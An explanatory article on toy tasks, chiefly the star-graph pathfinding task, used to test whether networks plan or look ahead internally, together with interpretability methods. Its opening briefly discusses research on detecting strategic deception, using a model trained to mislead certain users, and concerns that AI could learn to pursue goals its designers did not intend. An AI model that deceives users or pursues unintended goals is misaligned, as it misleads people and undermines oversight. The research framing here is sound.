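# Toy tasks that a neural network can solve only by a particular internal strategy

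## Why build a task that cannot be solved without a given strategy

In research on artificial neural networks, a toy task is a small artificial task whose rules and data the researcher fully controls. Some researchers design toy tasks that a network should be able to solve only by using a particular internal strategy, such as planning several steps ahead, searching through possible paths, tracking a changing situation or representing a goal. They train a network on the task, check that it succeeds, and then look inside it for the strategy. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

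Looking inside a network is worth the trouble because the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice does mislead Alice, but probably by reflex, without aiming to influence what she believes. This ambiguity is a practical obstacle to building a detector of strategic deception, because measuring the detector's accuracy requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples.

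If a tool for detecting planning indicates that a large language model is planning, nobody can know whether to trust the result until someone has tested the tool on one network known to plan and another known not to.

Such known cases particularly interest researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Some accounts of how AI could go wrong assume a system that has learned to search for actions that achieve a goal, which may differ from the one its designers trained it for. In 2023 a group of alignment researchers proposed to study learned search in a setting small enough to analyse in detail, by training small networks similar to language models to find the shortest path through a maze. The network would receive the maze as a list of connections between neighbouring cells, with a start and an end, rather than as a picture. Most of the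 mazes contained no loops, so after one wrong turn at a fork, the path could reach the target only by doubling back. The group therefore expected a successful network to represent something about the path ahead. It also listed less interesting outcomes, in which a network might memorise mazes or rely on heuristics such as stored solutions to recurring patterns. The group warned that sophisticated search and crude heuristics could be hard to tell apart.

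Another way to get a network with known workings is to write it by hand. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a network, and Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, used it to assemble 121 test programs with matching networks. Researchers know the mechanisms of these networks for certain, but the weights were not trained, and a tool that works on them may fail on the less tidy weights that training produces. Training a network on a toy task produces weights of this second kind, and researchers still know the network's strategy from an argument about the task. Such a network is a kind of model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a property so that they can study that property. Researchers dispute how closely model organisms resemble ordinary models.

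### How a transformer computes and learns

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or part of a word; in a toy task it may stand for one cell of a maze. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A standard layer, as Barez and colleagues describe it, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the list at one token can take in something from another. A multi-layer perceptron then transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there:

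list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + perceptron output

This running sum is called the residual stream. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations, and one run from an input to one output is called a forward pass.

Each layer can build only on what earlier layers have added, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into a single forward pass. A language model can get around this limit by writing intermediate text and reading it back. Researchers who want to know what happens inside the network prevent this and study latent computation, which takes place in the activations without appearing as text.

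Networks are usually trained by next-token prediction. The network gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. For answers of several tokens, researchers normally use teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each token while seeing the correct earlier tokens of the answer instead of its own predictions. Those correct tokens can reveal much of the rest of the answer, which is how the Clever Hans shortcut on the star graph arises.

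### From success to strategy

A toy task of this kind lets us infer a model's strategy from its performance. If no model can do the task well without strategy S, then a model that does it well must use S. The premise can hold only for a restricted class of models, because a large enough table listing the right answer to every possible input would solve any finite task without a strategy. A strategy is *strictly necessary* for a task when no model of a stated class can score above a stated level on the task without using it.

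Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a rare case in which a proof supports a claim of this form. They asked whether an agent needs a world model, here meaning the information required to predict what each action will lead to. Their class consists of agents that receive a goal and choose actions in an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The score has two parts: n, the longest sequence of sub-goals that the agent can handle, and δ, the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices alone determine the environment's transition probabilities, within an error that shrinks as the agent improves. The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Its choice reveals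 which alternative is likelier to succeed, and a series of such choices pins down the probability P of a given transition to within

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition that happens half the time, the choices of an agent with n = 50 and δ = 0.04 therefore reveal the probability to within about 0.10. But Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent's goals must come true immediately after its first action, even a perfect agent's choices place no useful limit on the transition probabilities, and the agent needs no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the necessity result to agents that see only part of their environment.

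Toy tasks seldom come with a proof that only one strategy can solve them, so their designers rely on weaker arguments. One is that the answer depends on information that only the strategy supplies. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a star graph, in which several paths of equal length, called arms, run outwards from a centre. The model receives the shuffled list of links and the far end of one arm, and must name the first node on that arm. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the arms, so a model that has not connected the first node with the far end can only guess, and will be right one time in k if there are k arms. Any score reliably above that is evidence of lookahead, which means working out something about a later step in order to choose an earlier one. A fairly good score on mazes is weaker evidence, because a network that always turned in the general direction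 of the target would often choose correctly without considering the path beyond the fork.

Another reason to think a task requires a given strategy is that the network lacks the computation to solve it any other way. Suppose a model explored the arms of a star graph one after another. With ten arms of five nodes each, it could need 50 steps, but an eight-layer transformer that takes one step per layer can take only eight in a forward pass. This kind of argument is useful but easy to get wrong, because a layer can carry out many operations in parallel and it is hard to say how much a trained layer can do.

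Finally, the designer may argue that the network cannot have memorised the answer. Xu and colleagues gave the nodes random labels in every graph, shuffled the order of the links, and discarded any training graph that matched a test graph. Their failed runs show that these precautions worked. When a small transformer did not find a solution, its loss on the 100,000 training graphs kept falling, evidently because it was memorising them, but its accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance.

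Even when a task requires a network to compute a particular thing, the network may be able to compute it in more than one way. On the star graph, a model could start from the centre and follow all the arms outwards in parallel until one reached the target, or it could start from the target and trace its single arm back to the centre. Xu and colleagues point out that both methods work and take as many steps as the arm has links. But the first method tracks several possibilities at once, whereas the second only looks up one link after another, so a researcher who uses the task to study planning might get a network that never weighs options. Richens and colleagues similarly warn that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model but does not show whether the agent uses that model to plan.

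Failure is much weaker evidence than success. A network that stays at the chance rate may be unable to carry out the strategy, or training may not have found it. Xu and colleagues separated these possibilities. Large language models that they trained directly on star graphs with arms of six nodes never did better than guessing, yet some models trained only on arms of five nodes solved graphs with arms of six at rates well above chance. The network could therefore solve the longer problem, but direct training on it had not found the strategy. A network may also follow the right strategy but make mistakes in carrying it out, so a low score can hide the strategy from the researcher.

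### An example from psychology: the two-step task

Psychologists faced these difficulties before interpretability researchers did. They distinguish a habit (model-free) learner, which repeats whatever action preceded a reward, from a planning (model-based) learner, which uses a model of the task to predict where each action will lead. In most laboratory tasks the two behave alike. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) presents a task designed to distinguish them.

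On each trial, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* on 70% of trials and to state *b* on the other 30%, and option B does the reverse. These probabilities stay fixed. In either state, the person then chooses between two more options, each of which pays money with a probability that drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

Trials with a rare transition show which strategy a learner is using. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b*, which is the less likely outcome, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again because that choice was rewarded. A planner raises its estimate of the value of *b* and becomes more likely to choose B, which leads to *b* more often. The planner values A at 0.7 times the value of *a* plus 0.3 times the value of *b*, with the weights swapped for B. If the value of *b* rises by 0.10, the value of A therefore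 rises by 0.03 and the value of B by 0.07.

| What happened after choosing A | Habit learner leans towards | Planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition to *a*, reward | A | A |
| Common transition to *a*, no reward | B | B |
| Rare transition to *b*, reward | A | B |
| Rare transition to *b*, no reward | B | A |

Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice, as expected from habit, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as expected from planning. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning.

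Many laboratories adopted the task, and the planner's pattern became a standard sign of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, then showed by simulation that a learner could produce the pattern without looking ahead. One simulated learner, reward-as-cue, treats the outcome of the last trial as a signal for the next choice. It learns by trial and error to choose A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. These four rules reproduce the planner's column of the table exactly, though the learner never predicts where A or B will lead. A more refined learner, latent-state, uses the whole run of recent rewards to estimate which state is currently better, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if it is *a* and B if it is *b*.

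Whether these learners can be distinguished from a planner depends on the analysis. Only the most recent trial influences the reward-as-cue learner, while earlier trials also influence a planner's choices, so an analysis that includes earlier trials can tell the two apart. That analysis does not distinguish the latent-state learner from a planner. Akam and colleagues could still do so by fitting both models to 100,000 simulated trials, but they expected this to be harder with real data.

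Another weakness of the two-step task is that planning barely improves the score. In the simulations of Akam and colleagues, the best habit learner won on 55.8% of trials of the original task and the best planner on 55.7%, against 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same lack of advantage. A high score is therefore no evidence of planning, and researchers have to look for it in the pattern of choices. Akam and colleagues also simulated a simplified version with more predictable transitions and larger differences in reward. In that version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple habit learner on 59.4%, but the latent-state learner did about as well as the planner because the same changes had made the location of the last reward a better cue.

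This does not overturn the original findings about people. Akam and colleagues think it unlikely that Daw's volunteers used such rules, since they had only about 200 trials in which to discover them and were told beforehand how the task was built. The worry is greater for animals, which train for much longer and receive no instructions. By the same reasoning, it is greater still for neural networks, which may see many thousands of examples. Akam and colleagues suggest reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A leads mostly to *b*. A reward in *a* then no longer always favors the same next choice, and the four simple rules stop working. The version of the task in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* includes such reversals, signaled by a cue.

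By the definition above, planning was necessary for the pattern only within a narrow class of learners that keep no record of where the last reward came from. A learner with a slightly better memory could produce the pattern without planning.

### Looking inside the network

When behaviour cannot show which strategy is in use, Akam and colleagues suggest using brain recordings. Researchers who study artificial networks are better placed, since they can record and change any activation. They use their tools to confirm that a network trained on a toy task has the expected strategy, but they also want to use that network to test the tools. Doing both would be circular without an independent argument that the task requires the strategy.

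The simplest tool is the probe, a classifier trained to read a given quantity from a network's activations. To find out whether a maze-solving network represents its future path, a researcher runs it on many mazes, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict from them whether a particular cell lies on the path ahead. If the probe succeeds on new mazes, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract. But the network may not use the information, which could be a by-product with no effect on the output. The probe may also be doing the computation itself. The maze determines the path, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the path from activations that merely copy the input. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether a world model found in this way lies in the agent, in the probe or in the two jointly. Researchers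 therefore prefer simple probes, but these may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so a negative result is also inconclusive.

To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes accordingly. For example, they might run a network on two mazes that differ only in the position of the target, and copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second. If the network now heads for where the target was in the first maze, those activations carry information about the target that affects the network's choice. Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers remove part of the network by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see which abilities get worse.

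Both methods work well for finding the parts that matter, but less well for working out what those parts do. Barez and colleagues caution that a component with a strong effect may be only a small piece of the mechanism. Transformers also tend to hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may change nothing even though the network relies on that information.

The interventions can also mislead because the rest of the network has to work with the altered signals. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined a common way to judge whether a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections, explains the network's behaviour. The researcher replaces the signals outside the circuit and scores the circuit by how closely the output still matches that of the intact network. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits and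 counted how often the circuit that reproduced the network's answers less well on new inputs scored higher. For a task in which a language model has to complete a year with a later one, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other inputs and in 53.4% when they were zeros. They then took 100 persistent wrong rankings from across their tasks and restored selected signals from the intact network, which reversed 96 of them. A researcher who zeroes part of a network may therefore be partly measuring how the rest responds to signals it never receives in normal use.

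## The star graph: choosing a first step that depends on the last

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the star graph as a minimal task in which a model must work out the end of its answer before it can write the beginning. Xu and colleagues ask only for the first node of the correct arm, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan ask for the whole path, written from the centre outwards. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned every part of the path except the one that required lookahead, even though the longer answer might seem to give them more to learn from.

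A ten-node graph from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, shows why. Node 4 is the centre, and three arms lead out of it:

4 → 8 → 2 → 7

4 → 9 → 1 → 3

4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The network does not receive the arms in this tidy form. It receives the nine links in random order, for example

2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 4→8, 10→6, 9→1, 4→9, 8→2, 5→10

and then the centre, 4, and the end node, 7. It has to write 4, 8, 2, 7.

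The first node, 4, is easy because it appears in the question. The next node is hard because 4 links to 8, 5 and 9, and those three links don't show which node is on the way to 7. The rest is easy because 8 links only to 2, and 2 links only to 7.

Working backwards from 7 requires no choices. The only link into 7 comes from 2, and the only link into 2 comes from 8, so two lookups identify 8 as the right first node. But the network has to write the path forwards, so it must complete both lookups within the single forward pass that produces the 8. A network that cannot do this will pick one of the three arms at random and then follow it without error, usually to the wrong end.

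### The Clever Hans shortcut

Under teacher forcing, the network is trained on the path 4, 8, 2, 7 as three separate predictions. It must predict 8 from the graph and the 4, then 2 when it can already see the 8, then 7 when it can already see the 2. For the last two, it only needs to find the link that starts with the latest node and copy the node at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this use of the correct earlier part of the answer the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

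Copying works for writing the later nodes in both training and testing, but it harms learning by removing their training signal. Once the network can copy, its loss on the 2 and the 7 falls almost to zero, and those tokens stop changing its weights. The only remaining loss is on the 8, where guessing among three arms gives a loss of −log(1/3), or about 1.10. More data would not help, because every new graph allows the same copying.

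To explain why the network can't learn the lookups from that one token, Bachmann and Nagarajan picture training as a search for the right sequence of operations. On a long arm, the network has to chain several lookups, and it finds the first node only if every lookup is right. If even one is wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary node, so getting the others right doesn't reduce the loss. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations to try. This informal argument assumes that the network has to find each step separately. But every step on the star graph is the same lookup, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network predisposed to repeat one operation would have only the ten candidates to try.

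### The original experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of using attention. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with labels drawn at random from 100 possibilities. They then tested it on new graphs of the same shape, so an unfamiliar size or layout could not explain a failure.

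The table shows the percentage of complete paths that GPT-2 Large wrote correctly. The last column comes from a version of the task in which the model had to give only the first node. Arm lengths include the centre node.

| Graph | Chance rate | Ordinary training | Path reversed | Earlier answer hidden | First node only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
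| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 18.9 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

With ordinary training, GPT-2 Large, the small transformer and Mamba did no better than guessing on any of the graphs. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, where the chance rate is 20%, the small transformer scored 19.1% and Mamba 20.2%. Too little training is unlikely to explain these results, since Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the models that took less compute to train for up to 500 passes through the data.

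To check that the networks were copying, the researchers replaced the correct first node with a random neighbour of the centre. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed that node's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This failure differs from the accumulation of small errors, a more familiar objection to next-token prediction. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. On the star graph, the whole error occurs at the first step. Given the correct first node, the small transformer made almost no mistakes, even on arms of 40 nodes.

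In the reversed version, the network starts at the end node and writes the path back to the centre, so it can copy each node from a single link. All three networks scored above 96% on graphs with up to ten arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that the networks are capable of the backward solution. The result supports only a weaker conclusion, because a network that writes down each node before looking up the next never has to chain lookups inside a forward pass.

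The version with a hidden answer is better evidence of latent lookahead. In this *teacherless* setup, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier answer tokens with uninformative placeholders during both training and testing, so the network had to work out every node from the graph and the question. GPT-2 Large then solved several of the graphs almost perfectly. On the five-arm graph, it learned the nodes closest to the goal first and the first node last, as expected if it was building the path backwards. But the method was unreliable. The small transformer succeeded only on the graph with two five-node arms, Mamba failed on every graph, and in most of the failures the network could not fit its training data.

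The last column of the table shows that removing the later nodes from the task did not help, so the shortcut was not keeping the network from a solution that it would otherwise have found. GPT-2 Large needed the later nodes, but in a form that it could not copy.

The star graph shows that training on next tokens may fail to produce a predictor that plans, even for an easy problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan use this to answer the defence that a good enough predictor would plan, since any sequence can in principle be produced one token at a time. They suspect that the same failure occurs in fiction. An author may have to settle a character's secret before writing the early scenes that depend on it, but a model in training can predict the later revelation from the scenes already on the page. It might then learn to write arbitrary conflicts and contrive resolutions afterwards. They say it is unclear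 whether the failure extends to ordinary text. In their one experiment beyond graphs, a small transformer learned to add three-digit numbers from fewer examples when they hid the earlier digits of the answer.

### How small changes make the task learnable

Frydenlund accepts the original result but disputes that next-token prediction is at fault. In his 2024 paper, he trained a small transformer 11 times for each of several arm counts, counting a run as successful if it got at least 95% of paths right. No run succeeded on the original task, and every run succeeded on the reversed one. He also proved that a transformer of the usual kind can represent a solution, so the obstacle lies in training. The number of layers in the solution grows in proportion to the length of the arms or, for a more complicated method, with its logarithm.

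Part of the difficulty comes from how the task presents the graph. In most language models, information can flow only from earlier positions to later ones, so the network needs one procedure to join the links 8→2 and 2→7 when 8→2 comes first, and another when 2→7 comes first. Frydenlund therefore kept the links of each arm together and in order, and shuffled only the arms. With the question placed before the graph, all 11 runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five.

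Without the shuffle, however, the task no longer requires lookahead. Each arm appears intact in the list, so its first node is always the same distance before its end node. A network can find the end node and count back a fixed number of positions without tracing any links.

The changes in Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, avoid this problem. He used small eight-layer transformers, generated new graphs throughout training, and gave each run up to 100 million examples. Without further changes, the networks still only guessed, even on a graph of nine nodes. He then tried several modifications:

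- **Ordered links.** The arms are mixed together, but the links of any one arm appear in order from the centre outwards. No fixed distance separates the first node from the end node.
- **Masking.** Blanks replace some of the earlier answer tokens during training.
- **Ranking future nodes.** At each step, the network also learns to score the remaining nodes of the path in order, and above all the nodes on other arms.
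- **Random goals.** During training, the question names a random node on the arm instead of always naming the last one.
- **Mixed lengths.** The graphs vary in the length of their arms, in testing as well as in training.
- **Trees.** Most training graphs have arms with side branches, and the network has to list the nodes branch by branch. When it jumps from the end of one branch to the start of the next, there is no link to copy. The test still uses star graphs.

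The table shows the percentage of runs, normally out of five, that got more than 95% of paths right. A dash means Frydenlund gives no result for that combination.

| Training | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 5 nodes | 3 arms of 7 nodes | 3 arms of 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ordered links | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Masking | 60 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Ranking future nodes | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
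| Random goals | 100 | 40 | 80 | – |
| Mixed lengths (up to the length shown) | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Trees | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Every change made small graphs learnable but failed on larger ones. Ranking did best. All of its runs succeeded on graphs with three arms of 12 nodes, but none reached 95% on five arms of that length or on three arms of 15. Those runs all beat guessing, so longer training might have brought them to 95%. Frydenlund acknowledges that ranking is the only method in the table that goes beyond next-token prediction, so his case against Bachmann and Nagarajan depends on the other methods.

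### Learning the long problem from shorter ones

According to Frydenlund, most of these successes occurred because the training included easier versions of the hard step. In the earlier path 4, 8, 2, 7, if a blank hides the 8 while the network predicts the 2, the network cannot copy, but it can find the 2 by looking one link back from the goal. Predicting the 8 takes the same lookup twice. On a longer arm, each node takes one more lookup than the node after it, so the exercises get harder gradually. Random goals and mixed lengths provide a similar progression across different graphs, since some goals are only a step or two from the centre. Ordinary training on the original task lacks this progression, because the network can solve all the easier exercises by copying and needs lookups only for the hardest.

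This account corrects the original one by showing that the copying shortcut does not have to be blocked, as long as the network gets practice at easier versions of the lookahead. With random goals and mixed lengths, networks can learn the task even though the shortcut is still available for every node after the first.

Frydenlund's stronger claim, that such practice is necessary, is harder to assess. He also trained networks on trees that could fork into several branches at once. These trees also contain smaller versions of the problem, but with four or five arms of five nodes, no run reached 95%, although every run beat guessing. He explains that this training explicitly rewards the network for spreading its predictions over several branches, which is how a failing network behaves on the star graph. He may be right, but he proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Without an independent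 way to tell which subtasks will help, the theory can fit almost any result. Frydenlund also leaves open why a network should need subtasks at all.

Frydenlund also questions whether the star graph tests planning. In one experiment, the network had to list the first and last node of every arm before writing the path, with the arms sorted by the label of one of the two nodes. In two of the four layouts, the sorting determined which node to write first, so the network only had to find the other end of the same arm, without choosing between options. It learned to sort the labels but matched the ends at random. On graphs with four arms, it was right a quarter of the time for the first pair, a third for the second and half for the third, as fewer options remained. Only 4 of 80 runs across all the layouts and graph sizes learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing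 an arm from scattered links, whether or not the network also has to make a decision.

Small details of the set-up also had large effects. With random goals, 16 of 20 runs on arms of five nodes succeeded, but only 3 of 20 did when Frydenlund went back to a fixed set of training graphs, 100 possible labels and a question placed after the graph. Another group had reported that random goals did not work. A researcher who ran the experiment once or twice could easily have reached the same conclusion.

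Frydenlund has shown that standard training can teach a standard transformer to look ahead on small star graphs, so the original failure does not show that next-token prediction is generally unable to teach this. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for some exceptions, including models already trained to find paths step by step. But they expected the failure to extend to other tasks that require lookahead. Frydenlund expects it to be much weaker in complex tasks, because it depends on an unusually uniform problem in which the next token can nearly always be found from the previous one. Ordinary text is far more varied, which favours his view, but neither paper tested this. His methods stop working on graphs of quite modest size, and he notes that other researchers met similar limits on more general graphs. Xu and colleagues set out to measure how far newer and larger models can get.

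### Predicting several tokens at once

Ranking did best in Frydenlund's experiments, and a related method, multi-token prediction, has become common in large language models. The network has several output heads and learns to predict the next few tokens at each position instead of one. It still sees the correct earlier tokens in training, and it can still write one token at a time when it is used. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this method on two arms of five nodes in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. A network that learned to predict one extra token solved the task perfectly after training on 500,000 examples, while a network trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% however much data it had.

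Huang and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction works only by disabling the shortcut. They devised a variant in which the path forks at every intermediate node, forming a binary tree. Each of these nodes leaves two candidates for the next, so the network cannot find the next node simply by copying. Next-token training began to work on this variant, and improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or network size was limited, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it does more than remove the shortcut.

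The improvement in next-token training is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues caution that a tree of fixed shape allows only a finite number of problems, and that a large network with enough data might memorise them all. The comparison also cannot separate two effects of using a tree. The tree removes the shortcut, but after each correct turn it also leaves a shorter version of the same problem, which is the kind of practice Frydenlund considers essential.

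To explain how the extra prediction helps, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest useful case, two arms of three nodes. Suppose the path is 4, 8, 7. The list of links contains the pair 8, 7, and the question at the end gives the goal, 7, and then the centre, 4. From the final position, the network must predict the 8 and, as its extra token, the 7. The extra prediction is easy because the goal is always one position back, so it trains the first layer to fetch the token one position earlier.

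The hard prediction needs the same habit of fetching from the previous position. At the final position, the first layer fetches the 7 from the question. In the list of links, where 8 stands just before 7, it copies the 8 to the position of the 7. The second layer then only has to find the 7 in the list and read off the 8 stored there. With next-token training alone, the training signal reaches the first layer only through a second layer that has not yet learned anything. Huang and colleagues proved that at the start of training, this signal pushes the first layer away from fetching the previous position.

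The proof covers a single backward lookup, with some weights held fixed and the layers trained one after the other. But Huang and colleagues found signs of a similar process in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on star graphs with five arms of five nodes. When trained to predict the next token, the transformer got 97% of its training examples right but only 20% of new ones, and it attended mainly to the centre when choosing the first node. When trained to predict three tokens at a time, it got every new example right and attended strongly to the end node, mostly in its third and fourth layers. This is consistent with working backwards from the goal, although attention to the end node does not reveal each backward step. Researchers have traced such steps more fully in a network trained on trees.

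The benefit was uneven on less artificial problems. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the network predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

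### What a designer has to check

The argument that the star graph requires lookahead applies only to test scores, and it held throughout these experiments. It doesn't cover what training rewards, which in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments was mostly copying. A designer therefore has to find the easiest way to predict each token in the answer from everything the network can see when it predicts that token during training.

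Accuracy averaged over all the tokens can hide the problem. Suppose a graph has five arms of five nodes each, counting the centre. Under teacher forcing, a network that guesses the first node after the centre and copies the other three gets the first node right 20% of the time, which is chance. Its average accuracy over the four nodes is still 80%, which looks like substantial progress towards planning.

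Repairing the training signal can also affect which method the network learns. Frydenlund points out that when masking hides only some of the earlier nodes, the network can predict a hidden stretch by working forwards from the last visible node, as well as backwards from the goal. These forward steps fill gaps in an arm that has already been chosen, but do not determine which arm to choose. Frydenlund could not say how much practice in one direction helps with the other.

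## Measuring how many steps ahead a model can plan on the star graph

On the smallest graphs that Bachmann and Nagarajan tried, finding the first node took three backward lookups, and every network trained in the ordinary way guessed that node. Their experiments did not show whether a network could learn to chain two lookups. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues lengthened the arms one link at a time to find where learning stops. They also designed the task so that a model could not succeed by an easier method.

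The model has to name only the first node of the correct arm, so it has no earlier part of the answer to copy from, and the whole training signal comes from the one choice that needs lookahead. All the arms are equally long, and the goal is the end of a randomly chosen arm. If the arms differed in length, some questions would need fewer steps than others, and a model could raise its score by solving only the short ones.

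Each training run uses graphs of the same depth and number of arms. Mixing depths would have included easier examples, which made the task learnable in Frydenlund's experiments, and Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn the strategy without them. For the same reason, they distinguish their work from that of Saparov and colleagues, whose training included shallower problems.

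The depth of a graph is the number of links from the centre to the goal, and Xu and colleagues count one planning step per link. The path 4, 8, 2, 7 has a depth of three. The earlier tables count the centre as part of each arm, so their arms of five nodes have a depth of four. Tracing back from the 7 takes two lookups to reach the 8, and a third would confirm that the 8 is next to the centre. Xu and colleagues left out depth two because a single lookup of the goal's only link then gives the answer.

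### What an above-chance score proves

Guessing is right half the time with two arms but only a tenth of the time with ten, so raw accuracy is hard to compare. Xu and colleagues rescale it into a skill score, where k is the number of arms:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect answers give 1. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.40 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. If a model solves some questions and guesses the rest, its skill is the share it solves.

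Xu and colleagues counted a score as above chance if random guessing would do at least as well no more than 1 time in 100,000. On 100 questions with ten arms, guessing gets about 10 right, and a model has to get at least 26 right, which is a skill of 0.18. They ran the test with two, three, four, five and ten arms, and credited a model with a depth if it passed at that depth with any of these numbers of arms.

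They take a pass as evidence of latent planning at that depth. The argument is strong. At depth three, the link into the goal and the links out of the centre share no node, so a model that used only those links would have to guess which arm is right. It has to use the links in between, since the labels are random and the list is shuffled, leaving nothing else in the input that can replace them. Ruling out a wrong arm also requires these links, because the model has to connect the arm's first node to its end to determine that the goal is not there.

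The argument establishes which links the answer depends on, but not how many operations the network performs in sequence. A transformer could join neighbouring links into stretches of two across the whole graph at once, then join those into stretches of four, and then eight, so an arm of seven links would take three rounds. "Seven steps" therefore describes the problem, which a network might solve in fewer steps. A model can also pass the test while solving only a fifth of the questions.

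### How far the models got

Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with 1.6 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned several pretrained language models by training them further on the star graph. The Qwen models come from Alibaba, and the number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth learned | Numbers of arms solved at that depth |
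|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

In every setting the table counts as solved, the model's skill was at least 0.96. Adding one more link generally reduced it to about zero. Qwen3-32B is 20,000 times the size of the small transformer but learned to look only two steps further ahead. Greater size helped more with handling additional arms. The small transformer did not even learn to name a neighbour of the centre reliably on graphs with ten arms, whereas Qwen2.5-7B solved ten-arm graphs of depth three.

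The number of nodes does not explain the failures. GPT-4o solved graphs of 31 nodes (ten arms of three links) but failed on graphs of 13 nodes (two arms of six). Xu and colleagues also increased the small transformer's layers from 8 to 16 and then 32, and separately tried wider layers and more attention heads, but no version learned depth four. Frydenlund's unmodified networks failed at that depth too, even with far more training examples.

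The ceiling is less well defined at the upper end. Qwen3-32B learned depth five with four and five arms but not with two or three, and GPT-4o failed at that depth only with four arms. A fixed limit on depth would not leave such gaps, so whether training finds the strategy near the ceiling may be partly luck. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 graphs, ten times each. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling, but they think this unlikely because the failures are so abrupt and the Qwen models still failed with more data.

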